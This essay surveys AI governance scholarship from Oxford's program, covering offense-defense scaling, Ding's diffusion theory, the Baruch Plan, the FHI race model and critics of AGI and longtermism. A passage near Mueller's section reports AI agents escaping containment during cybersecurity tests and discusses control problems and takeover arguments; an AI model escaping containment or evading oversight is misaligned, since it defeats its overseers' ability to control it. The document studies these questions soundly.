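As both sides invest more, the attacker does better at first and then worse, for the same reason in both columns. When investment is low, the defense is full of gaps, and each extra unit lets the attacker exploit more of them. But the number of flaws and the length of the front are limited, so the defender eventually covers nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and illustrate it with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies kept the Germans guessing about the landing site, so the German army had to spread out. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have held every plausible beach.

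The pattern depends on the defender's ability to cover everything, and missile defense is probably an exception. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in each other's way. If both sides double their missiles, the expected number of hits doubles. Defending drones can hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a swarm might eventually saturate the air around a target, though they are far from certain.

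AI matters here because it can raise both sides' investment at very little cost. In the model, tools that find software flaws automatically have the same effect as hiring many more people to look for them. That would favor attackers at first, but defenders in the long run if they could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. The short-run prediction is less certain than it looks, because two sides with similar tools may find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is useless to the attacker.

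The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published the article in a special issue on emerging technology and strategic stability, alongside work by security scholars such as Michael Horowitz and Caitlin Talmadge. Garfinkel and Dafoe also wrote about the subject for a policy audience that December, in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. In the journal article, they took no position on whether a shift toward offense makes war more likely, because scholars disagreed about that.

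This was sensible, because the concept itself was in dispute. Glaser and Kaufmann had written partly to answer critics who said that the balance had no agreed definition and couldn't be measured. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result probably helps such sceptics somewhat. If the balance changes with the amount each side spends, it is harder to say that a whole era favors offense or defense, and Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that the theory may need substantial revision. A later GovAI paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, questions another common belief, that states are always worse off as attack gets easier. In its model, states are worst off when attack is neither very easy nor very hard, because deterrence is then expensive and the wars that do happen are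 large.

### Ding's theory of diffusion and national power

Ding and Dafoe had applied to AI the idea that a technology matters most through its effects on the rest of the economy, and Ding's own theory grew out of that idea. He finished his doctorate at Oxford in 2021, and Princeton University Press published his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in 2024.

Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are decisive in the rise of great powers. These technologies keep improving and have uses in most industries, but they raise national productivity only when a great many firms have adopted them, which takes decades. In his view, the country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology fastest, even if somebody else invented it. He disagrees with the many scholars who explain the rise of great powers by "leading sectors". They think a country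 that dominates the new industries of its time, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, earns large profits and overtakes its rivals.

He gives most of the credit to education, because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to particular factories and offices, not just a few brilliant inventors. Their training has ranged from evening lectures for British mechanics to computer science degrees.

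Ding compares the two explanations in three industrial revolutions. Britain led in the first because mechanization spread through many of its industries. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan, in the third, is the most useful case. Its firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s, so a leading-sector theorist should have expected it to overtake the United States, but it did not. Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster through the American economy. He adds a statistical comparison of a larger set of countries and concludes that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI.

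Political scientists received Ding's book well, and it won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations. GovAI's *Book Talk* lists other work by Ding in journals including *International Studies Quarterly* and the *European Journal of International Relations*. The most detailed criticism of the book is in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). All four reviews praise the book, but three raise serious difficulties.

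Daniel Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but doubts that Ding's theory is much use for thinking about the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose and politicians have little interest in policies that take decades to show benefits. He also finds Ding's book "devoid of politics", because it says little about who wins and loses when a technology spreads. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding does not specify beforehand what a good training system looks like, so he risks calling a system good because diffusion followed. They also want more on foreign suppliers, technical standards and trade, since countries do not spread technology in isolation.

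Ding's reply is stronger on some points than on others. He cites methods that use patents to identify general-purpose technologies before their full effects appear. He concedes that effective training has taken different forms, but says its function stayed the same. He hypothesizes that diffusion has weaker lobbies than a policy that enriches one industry, because it benefits many people a little. He answers the complaint about impatient politicians by saying that his job was to find out how technology affects great powers, and that acting on the answer is their job. This seems fair, since a theory can be true even if politicians find it inconvenient.

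David Kang offers a simpler explanation of the Japanese case, that Japan had too few people. He puts the 1990s populations at 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States, so Japan would have needed three times America's income per head to match the size of its economy. His American figure is too high. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so Japan would have needed about twice America's income per head, which would still have been very hard to achieve.

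Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because its income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its economy reached 71% of the size of America's. These two figures can hardly have been measured in the same way. Japan had half of America's population, so an economy 71% as large would have given it an income per head about 40% above America's. Ding has probably taken one figure at purchasing power parity and the other at market exchange rates. If 85% is right for income per head, Japan's economy was only a little over 40% as large as America's, which supports Kang's argument. However, population cannot explain why Japanese productivity stalled, and Ding's theory is mainly about productivity.

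The historian Victor Seow, the most sympathetic of the reviewers, notes that historians of technology have long preferred to study how technologies are used rather than how they are invented. He asks who decides that a technology has spread successfully, since official statistics can make a patchy system look coherent. The book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, has also reached scholars of science and technology in East Asia through a review by Greene (2026).

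Ding's theory is in tension with the worry about races in Dafoe's 2018 agenda. If AI behaves like electricity, a country gains little by inventing it first and has less reason to rush. Countries might still have reason to race for the most advanced systems, which could give their owner a military advantage long before they spread through the economy. Wei and Solingen raise a similar doubt about Ding's theory by asking whether AI is unique, because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion.

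### Lessons from the first nuclear proposals

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the history behind Dafoe's idea of an international AI monopoly. In March 1946 a group of experts led by J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. In June Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a tougher version that would punish violators swiftly, remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

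Zaidi and Dafoe draw the hopeful lesson that an extreme proposal can become official policy if the technology is spectacular enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed, as many Americans did in 1946 after a catastrophic war and two atomic bombings. Their discouraging lesson is that support for the plan was often shallow or cynical, and that personal ambition and confusion shaped the plan at every stage. Baruch rewrote the experts' plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it.

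A better-run process would probably have failed too. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage favored one side. Starting with the survey would have revealed Soviet secrets while the Americans kept their bombs. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like preparation for an attack. Stalin had also already committed to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different history, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 and more accommodating leaders had followed.

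Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about comparing nuclear weapons with AI. They point out that private companies are developing AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test more easily than a piece of software. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once its ability to retaliate is certain, while the value of better AI has no obvious ceiling. There may also be no event like Hiroshima to convince the public of the danger before governments have to act. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that they are generalizing from a single episode.

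Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, gives the fullest account of how scholars used this history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and repeatedly cites Zaidi and Dafoe on secrecy, the failure of the Baruch Plan and the limits of the analogy. Critics of such comparisons say that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful because it can supply concepts, warn against failed policies and make ambitious proposals respectable.

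The case for treating past failures as warnings is convincing, since a policy that failed under easier conditions will probably fail under harder ones. Hatz also concludes that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals "politically viable", which is a much stronger claim than Zaidi and Dafoe's finding supports. They found that Americans took such a proposal seriously, but thought agreement with the Soviet Union was hardly possible.

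Others have drawn different lessons from this history. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from catching up. They infer that the United States and China will not agree on AI until the two countries share an idea of what stability means. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a lead secret. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a non-proliferation treaty for AI and verified limits on its use, find serious problems with both, and turn to an international monopoly.

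Some of this uptake came from people connected to Oxford's AI governance research. Ord worked at FHI, and the paper on an international monopoly is on the website of a later Oxford group, the AI Governance Initiative. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the nuclear study, but Dafoe co-wrote both. Organizers of AI safety courses have also adopted the nuclear study, and BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints several of its lessons for students. Hatz's review and the use that Tallberg and colleagues made of the study are better evidence of outside interest.

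### Did it help to leave out superintelligence?

The discipline may have accepted work that used familiar theories and left superintelligence out. The two journal articles fit this pattern well. Ding and Dafoe start from the economics of externalities and decades of debate about strategic goods, and they thank several established political scientists for comments. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize definitions that their readers already knew. Neither argument requires AI that outperforms humans in every area. Ding's book is about power transitions, one of the oldest subjects in the field, and his reviewers could argue with him about Germany and Japan without taking a position on the future of AI.

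The nuclear study is an exception, because Zaidi and Dafoe write openly about existentially dangerous technologies, thank Bostrom for his help, and cite his work on superintelligent AI. They also concede that the accident risks of AI may seem "fantastic". Tallberg and colleagues and Hatz still used their findings. But the study was a working paper, so it never had to pass journal peer review in that form, and readers could use its history without sharing Zaidi and Dafoe's concern about existential risk.

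Hatz's review is further evidence against the simple version. It gives a respectful hearing to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that is explicitly about superintelligence. They suggest that rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure, much as nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation. Hatz treats this as an adaptation of deterrence theory, in a chapter for an academic handbook on the global governance of AI. So by 2025, at least, superintelligence was no bar to discussion when an argument came in a form that security scholars recognized. (Hatz did include preprints and reports, so a place in the review does not mean that a journal had accepted the work.)

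Familiar theory was also not enough to win attention, since none of the four general reviews of AI governance cites either journal article. Ding's book did much better, and timing may have helped. Drezner describes the years since 2008 as a boom for theorists of power transition, because people wanted to know whether China would overtake the United States. A book on that question would have found readers whatever its author thought about superintelligence. A proper test would compare these works with similar papers that did rely on superintelligence, including any that security journals rejected, but journals do not publish their rejections.

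## Why did some scholars of world politics reject the race and superintelligence framing?

Some scholars of world politics rejected the ideas that AI developers are in a race and that the prize might be superintelligence. Oxford's narrower arguments did not depend on either idea, and Dafoe's group was seldom the target. Most of these scholars were responding to defense officials, technology executives and popular forecasts, and they disputed facts and concepts more than the ethics of longtermism. But FHI had produced an exact version of the race idea, and the objections are easier to judge against that version than against newspaper headlines.

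### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

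A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader wins, and its safety level is:

s = Δ / e, with a maximum of 1

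For example, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the rival accepts defeat, it has a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3. To overtake the leader, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected value of just under 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the rival could have expected 0.4 from losing but almost 0.5 from cutting its safety and winning. The leader therefore can't go above 0.6 without giving the rival a reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 40%. At an enmity of 1, the same gap gives a 70% chance of disaster.

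| Capability gap | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both teams would do better with an agreement. In the worked example, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.3. If the rival could credibly promise not to overtake, the leader could choose complete safety, and their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and negotiating limits, and they do not argue for going faster.

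Their more surprising result concerns information. Take two teams at enmity 1, each with a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the formulas give no risk at all. The average risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, because a small cut changes the result only if the scores happen to be close. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut them. (The ranking is not fixed. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself.)

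These results depend heavily on the assumptions that there is one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, that safety always slows a team down, and that no government, court or customer demands a minimum of safety. The top row of the table shows how much the scoring rule matters. Disaster is certain when two equally capable teams have even slight enmity, because either team can win the whole prize by cutting safety very slightly. Economists get a similar result for identical firms in a price war, but real firms usually escape it because their products differ and their customers don't all switch at once. The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has measured the enmity between two AI companies.

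The assumption of a single winner depends on superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues suppose that the first true AI would be extremely powerful. If AI instead spreads like electricity, as Ding thinks, a team loses much less by coming second, so it would mind a rival's success less and the risk would fall. A scholar who doubts that superintelligence is coming therefore has some reason to doubt the race too.

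People who worry about AI catastrophe also raised doubts about the race. Katja Grace, who led the forecasting survey that became the Oxford program's most-cited publication, pointed out in Time that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, so rushing could be the wrong strategy. Grace wrote that much depends on how much safety a slower pace adds and on whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. The model can represent both factors. At an enmity of 0.25, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that developers who plainly behave as if they were racing may simply have misjudged the prizes.

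### Does talk of a race create one?

The best-known early objection was to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of this description from those of an actual race. Either the description or the race itself could encourage developers to skimp on safety, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation. Both worked at Cambridge, and their paper shared the best paper award at the conference on AI, ethics and society where the Oxford group later published.

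The critics were hardly opponents of FHI. Armstrong and colleagues had thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions of their model, and Dafoe conceded in 2018 that talk of an arms race could help bring one about. The two sides still disagreed about how carefully researchers should use the word "race", since a model that warns of a race can also lead people to see one.

American officials have since made the trade-off in the model explicit. In a May 2026 article for Lawfare, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, as saying that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". They also quote Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by innovating faster, without new burdens on developers. A 2023 paper from the London think tank Chatham House had warned that a state intent on racing might ignore ethical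 principles altogether if it thought gaining an advantage was urgent enough.

These statements show that politicians use the race to justify speed, but not that the word "race" caused the hurry. An official who fears China would want to move fast whatever anyone called it. It is even harder to blame Oxford for the hurry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored, traces the idea's success in Washington to technology companies and their newspaper advertisements, white papers and appearances before Congress. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used the prospect of Chinese dominance to oppose safety regulation, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues had concluded from the idea of a race.

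The objection is still popular. In June 2026 Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published an anthology against the race framing, with contributors including the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman. Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, called the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Harding recommends the Space Race as a better comparison because, although it was also a contest between superpowers, it led to diplomacy and shared rules.

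### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, objected that the term "arms race" was inaccurate. He observed that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He then applied a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved "arms race" for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast. The historical norm was growth of 4–5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race spending grows by more than 10% a year and sometimes by as much as 25%.

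Military AI spending was far below this. One estimate for 2020 put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7% of the defense budget. Scharre gives a share of the budget, while Wallace's test is about growth, but even doubling AI spending in a single year would have increased the Pentagon's whole budget by only 0.7%.

Scharre was right about the arms race as Wallace defined it, at least in 2021. But his test has little bearing on *Racing to the Precipice*, because that paper is about whoever builds the first powerful AI, which may well be a company. Scharre leaves private investment out of his main figure because most of it doesn't go into weapons. He also accepts that countries may be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies.

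He also shares most of the worry behind the race framing, but he prefers the term "security dilemma", which describes how one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure, so that they respond in kind. Armies might then automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other, until wars move too fast for people to control. High-speed trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can stop trading when that happens, but nobody has the same authority over states at war.

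Scharre's other fear, a "race to the bottom" on safety, is very close to the FHI model. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Short of time, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and that effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. This is good evidence that a hurried military will skip tests, but weaker evidence that rivalry causes this, because the program's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor.

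He also answers the objection that militaries are too slow to race. A military can be slow on most of a project and still be reckless with part of it. The F-35 fighter, for example, went into production before its first test flight, yet the program took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

Scharre disagrees with the model about safety. He thinks armies have strong reasons to want weapons they can trust, so precautions have benefits for them as well as drawbacks, which makes cooperation easier. He recommends that states invest visibly in testing and tell each other about their procedures. This is compatible with the finding that information raises the risk, because that finding concerns information about capability. A state can reveal how thoroughly it tests its systems without revealing how good they are.

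Open Philanthropy helped pay for Scharre's article, as it had for the Oxford program, so the disagreement was partly among researchers with the same funder. Much of it was also about whether to call the competition a race. *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One", but its first paragraph describes states and companies trying to keep their strategic advantage and deny it to competitors.

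### Was it too early to govern general AI?

Another group of critics thought policymakers should deal with the AI that already existed. Büthe and colleagues took their view that it was premature to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from *Algorithms, Data, and Platforms* (2022), an article Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman wrote for their special issue. AGI usually means a system that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. Zysman is a political scientist. Nitzberg is the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research center that works on AI safety, so he is unlikely to have thought the long-term problem unimportant. In a note to the article, they write that they do not dismiss the eventual development of general AI. They also set aside military and geopolitical questions, which made up most of what Dafoe considered urgent.

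Zysman and Nitzberg had made the argument at greater length two years earlier in a Wilson Center paper also called *Governing AI* (2020), which describes machine learning as statistical inference from data. Such a system works well on a well-defined problem but poorly on cases unlike its training data. It can find a tumor more accurately than a specialist, but it cannot have a hunch about an oddly shaped one. It also lacks a toddler's common sense about physics, causes and social norms. Zysman and Nitzberg concluded that it would be "fanciful to legislate about something that does not yet exist" and preferred to discuss companies such as Clearview AI, whose face-recognition tool more than 600 law enforcement agencies had adopted with little scrutiny.

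Others thought the same about AI's prospects. Chatham House called it "technologically problematic" for governments to assume that machine intelligence would keep growing until it reached AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't establish the headline's claim about timing, though, because a researcher who doubted scaling could still expect AGI soon from another approach.

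Later developments have undermined the claim that AI consists of narrow tools. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, do research-level mathematics and operate other programs. Already in 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems written for that year's contest, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Engineers have also used language models to control robots.

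Zysman and Nitzberg's remarks about context and judgment have held up better. In late 2026, models could still fall short of skilled professionals on long, open-ended work that depends on judgment, but they were improving quickly, so this limit may not last.

Zysman and Nitzberg's advice in 2020 may still have been sound. Clearview AI was a real problem, and a legislature with limited time could sensibly start with it. They were also arguing about laws, while Dafoe had mostly proposed research, and studying a technology early is much easier to justify than regulating it early. Whether to wait depends on how much warning there will be and how long institutions take to build, and benchmark scores don't measure either of these.

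But Nitzberg and Zysman had themselves given a reason not to wait. According to Büthe and colleagues, they wrote in 2022 that governance and technology should ideally develop together, step by step, but that this was impossible because early choices are hard to reverse and there was only a "narrow window" to act. They were writing about the AI of the time, but if their argument is true of digital platforms, it seems likely to apply to more powerful systems too.

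### Is AGI a coherent idea?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, made a more fundamental objection. Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. (In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) he had rejected even the label "AI".) The argument first appeared in May 2024, and the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarizes it as three connected fallacies:

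- that a machine could have a general intelligence like a human's
- that machines would have human-like goals, desires and an urge to preserve themselves
- that superior powers of calculation would bring enormous power over the world

Mueller's case against generality is easier to defend as a point about definitions than as a forecast. People use "AGI" for very different things, and a model that can prove a theorem but lacks a professional's judgment is not intelligent in the way a person is. But a system with a mix of strengths unlike a person's could still be general enough to change the balance of power, and Dafoe defined advanced AI by its capabilities and dangers, without requiring it to resemble a human mind.

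Some popular writing does commit the second fallacy, but avoiding it doesn't remove the danger. The Center for a New American Security, Scharre's own think tank, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. An agent can do this without wanting freedom, if escaping helps it complete its assigned task. Mueller could therefore be right about machine desires, and developers would still have a serious control problem. But the incidents don't establish that a much more capable system would try to seize power, which the arguments for extinction risk require.

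The Internet Governance Project called Mueller's work the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind fears of AGI. That overlooks a lot of earlier work, including some from the Oxford program. In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel examined the classic arguments of Bostrom and others and found gaps in three places.

Garfinkel objected to the timing in the classic arguments, which usually involve a sudden jump from fairly limited AI to something vastly superhuman, with no time to notice mistakes. If progress is more gradual, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them. He also doubted that engineers would build a highly capable system first and worry about its goals afterwards. In machine learning the same training shapes both, and a cleaning robot that badly misunderstands what its owner wants will also clean badly. Finally, he questioned the step from "most possible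 goals would be disastrous for humans" to "the goals of a real system probably will be", because engineers don't choose goals at random.

These objections are better than Mueller's in one respect, because they don't depend on AGI being impossible. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can accept all of them. The failures of 2026 also fit Garfinkel's picture of gradual progress fairly well, since they appeared in systems that were far from all-powerful and people could study them. They fit his point about training less well, because the agents were highly capable and still did things their developers did not want, though Garfinkel never claimed this couldn't happen.

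### Prophecy in security studies

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, criticizes talk of AGI in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He compares it to religious prophecy, with a saved minority, a final catastrophe and a date in the near future. He names Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, the forecasting report *AI 2027* and Henry Kissinger's last book, but not the Oxford program or Bostrom.

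Lindsay's weakest argument is the logical one, that Kissinger and his co-authors contradict themselves and that anything follows from a contradiction. For example, they write that leaders would be unable to trust their best intelligence, and also that machines would kill with great precision. But an army can have accurate missiles and poor information about its enemy's plans. They also say that AI could end in loss of control or in the domination of one victor, but these are two possible scenarios, and being unsure which will happen is not a contradiction.

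Lindsay's argument about motives is stronger. He argues that AI companies gain from exaggeration because it attracts money, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in American data center investment by 2029. Defense contractors gain from fear of a Chinese victory, and safety rules would burden small competitors more than the large firms that ask for them. These motives are a reason to check such claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false. Interested parties also push in both directions. Some large firms ask for safety rules, while Andreessen invoked the race to avoid them.

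Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Sensors can observe and weapons can act, but in Lindsay's view only people can judge what a war is for and when to stop, because only they have something at stake. He admits that he cannot defend this view properly in a short article.

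Lindsay also sets a demanding standard, a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and no AI of late 2026 meets it. But the speed of recent progress makes near-certainty about 2041 hard to justify, and a machine that cares about nothing might still outperform human planners. Lindsay's point about caring is better understood as a claim about who should set the goals of a war, a question that progress on benchmarks cannot settle.

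Dafoe had in effect answered such critics before most of them wrote. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, his 2020 essay for effective altruists, he distinguished the superintelligence perspective, which is about a single AI agent far more capable than any human, from two broader ones. In one, a varied population of AI systems, some more like services or corporations than agents, gradually comes to do most of the important thinking. In the other, AI is a general-purpose technology that changes economies, politics and war, as electricity and engines did. He thought catastrophe was possible under all three, and that people worried mainly about superintelligence should study the other two as well.

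Much of Lindsay's agenda would fit under the general-purpose heading. He worries about officers who trust automation too much, states that blunder into long wars because they expect AI to win them, and a financial crisis when investors lose faith. Dafoe could have welcomed all of this as research on AI governance. But this reply has limits, because the superintelligence perspective mattered more to the program than its place as one of three suggests. It created much of the urgency that attracted effective altruists and their money. If a critic refuted it, most of Dafoe's questions would still be worth asking, but there would be much less reason to ask them first.

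Security scholars still disagree on the matter. Two months before Lindsay's article, the same University of Pennsylvania institute published a collection by authors who take an AGI race seriously, Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They consider whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands, and they doubt that traditional arms control would work. They also discuss whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason to worry less about ambiguity, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take fewer risks when they don't know where they stand. But those teams cannot attack each other, whereas a state that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is might attack while it still can.

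## What did critics object to in its longtermist premises and its institutions?

The security scholars mostly argued about whether superintelligence was coming. Some philosophers and AI ethics researchers instead objected that longtermism ignores injustice or descends from eugenics, and others that a small, well-funded circle was checking its own ideas. These critics were writing about FHI, effective altruism or AI safety as a whole, and rarely about Dafoe's group, so applying their criticisms to the governance program requires further argument.

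### Does longtermism hide injustice?

Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) attacks the movement and its Oxford founders, mainly MacAskill and Ord. It criticizes Bostrom and FHI in passing and never mentions the governance program.

Her argument starts with how effective altruists and longtermists measure wellbeing. They do it impersonally, from no particular point of view, so that they can compare lives in different countries, species and centuries. Longtermists also claim that humanity is living through a uniquely important and dangerous time, and that every additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Many people feel instead that morality is about how well people live, not how many of them there are. If both claims are true, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can be worth more than relief for millions of people now.

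Crary thinks this calculation is empty, because nobody can judge what is just while leaving out history and relationships. To understand the wrongs that Indigenous movements protest, people need to know how those wrongs came about and which institutions keep them going. Analysts who look only at wellbeing will miss these causes and recommend remedies that leave them in place. That suits rich donors, who can then think of themselves as saving the world without asking how the economy made them rich.

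Crary's main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements on emissions, but propose very little that would change the economic system. They also rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens, because it is less likely to kill everyone. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming. Ord says environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly, through political instability, and she asks why an indirect route should make the damage less urgent.

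Crary's question is a good one, but her main inference goes too far. Some effective altruists reply that their principles allow them to evaluate social movements and use evidence from sociology and political theory. Crary answers that their impersonal viewpoint prevents this. It is hard to see why, since anyone who wants to predict how a land reform would affect people's wellbeing needs to know who owns the land and how they got it. Such a calculation does leave out debts. Many people think a state that stole a community's land owes that community something, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. So Crary has a serious objection to judging actions only by their consequences, but she has not shown that people who do so overlook power.

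Much of Dafoe's 2018 agenda is about who will hold power over whom, and it covers inequality, repression and the dominance of a few firms. But he treats these mostly as dangers that AI might bring or worsen, and says much less about injustices that people have inherited. A milder version of Crary's complaint therefore applies to him.

### Does the pursuit of AGI descend from eugenics?

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a more sweeping criticism in 2024. Their thesis, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes for Gebru's own institute, is that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" is Torres's acronym for seven overlapping ideas and communities:

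- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely
- extropianism and cosmism, near-synonyms for the belief that humans should settle space and create or become new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- rationalism, a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason and decide
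- effective altruism and longtermism

One speaker at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* explained that the acronym began as a convenience, because connecting Bostrom, and then many others, to each ideology by name had become unmanageable. Gebru was mainly interested in eugenics. Torres had spent ten years in the movement, much of that time on AI safety, before turning against it.

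Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their evidence, which consists of writings by leading figures, investigative journalism about money and organizations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Francis Galton and later eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and in the 1990s genetic engineering revived the hope of improving people, this time within a single generation.
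2. The seven ideas share this ancestry, many of the same adherents, and an expectation that technology will bring either paradise or doom.
3. The prejudices of the first eugenicists survive in these communities, for example in a fixation on IQ.
4. People with these ideas drive and pay for the race to build AGI.
5. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can test properly whether it is safe, and the attempt to build it already harms workers, users and the environment.

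Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

An idea's ancestry is weak evidence of its merits. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, and researchers now use statistical methods descended from his to detect discrimination in hiring software. Ancestry matters if people still hold the objectionable attitudes they inherited, and showing that they do takes evidence about the present. Transhumanists can point out that they want people to choose enhancement freely, whereas the early eugenicists tried to stop "unfit" people from having children. Gebru and Torres doubt that the newer movement has abandoned the older attitudes.

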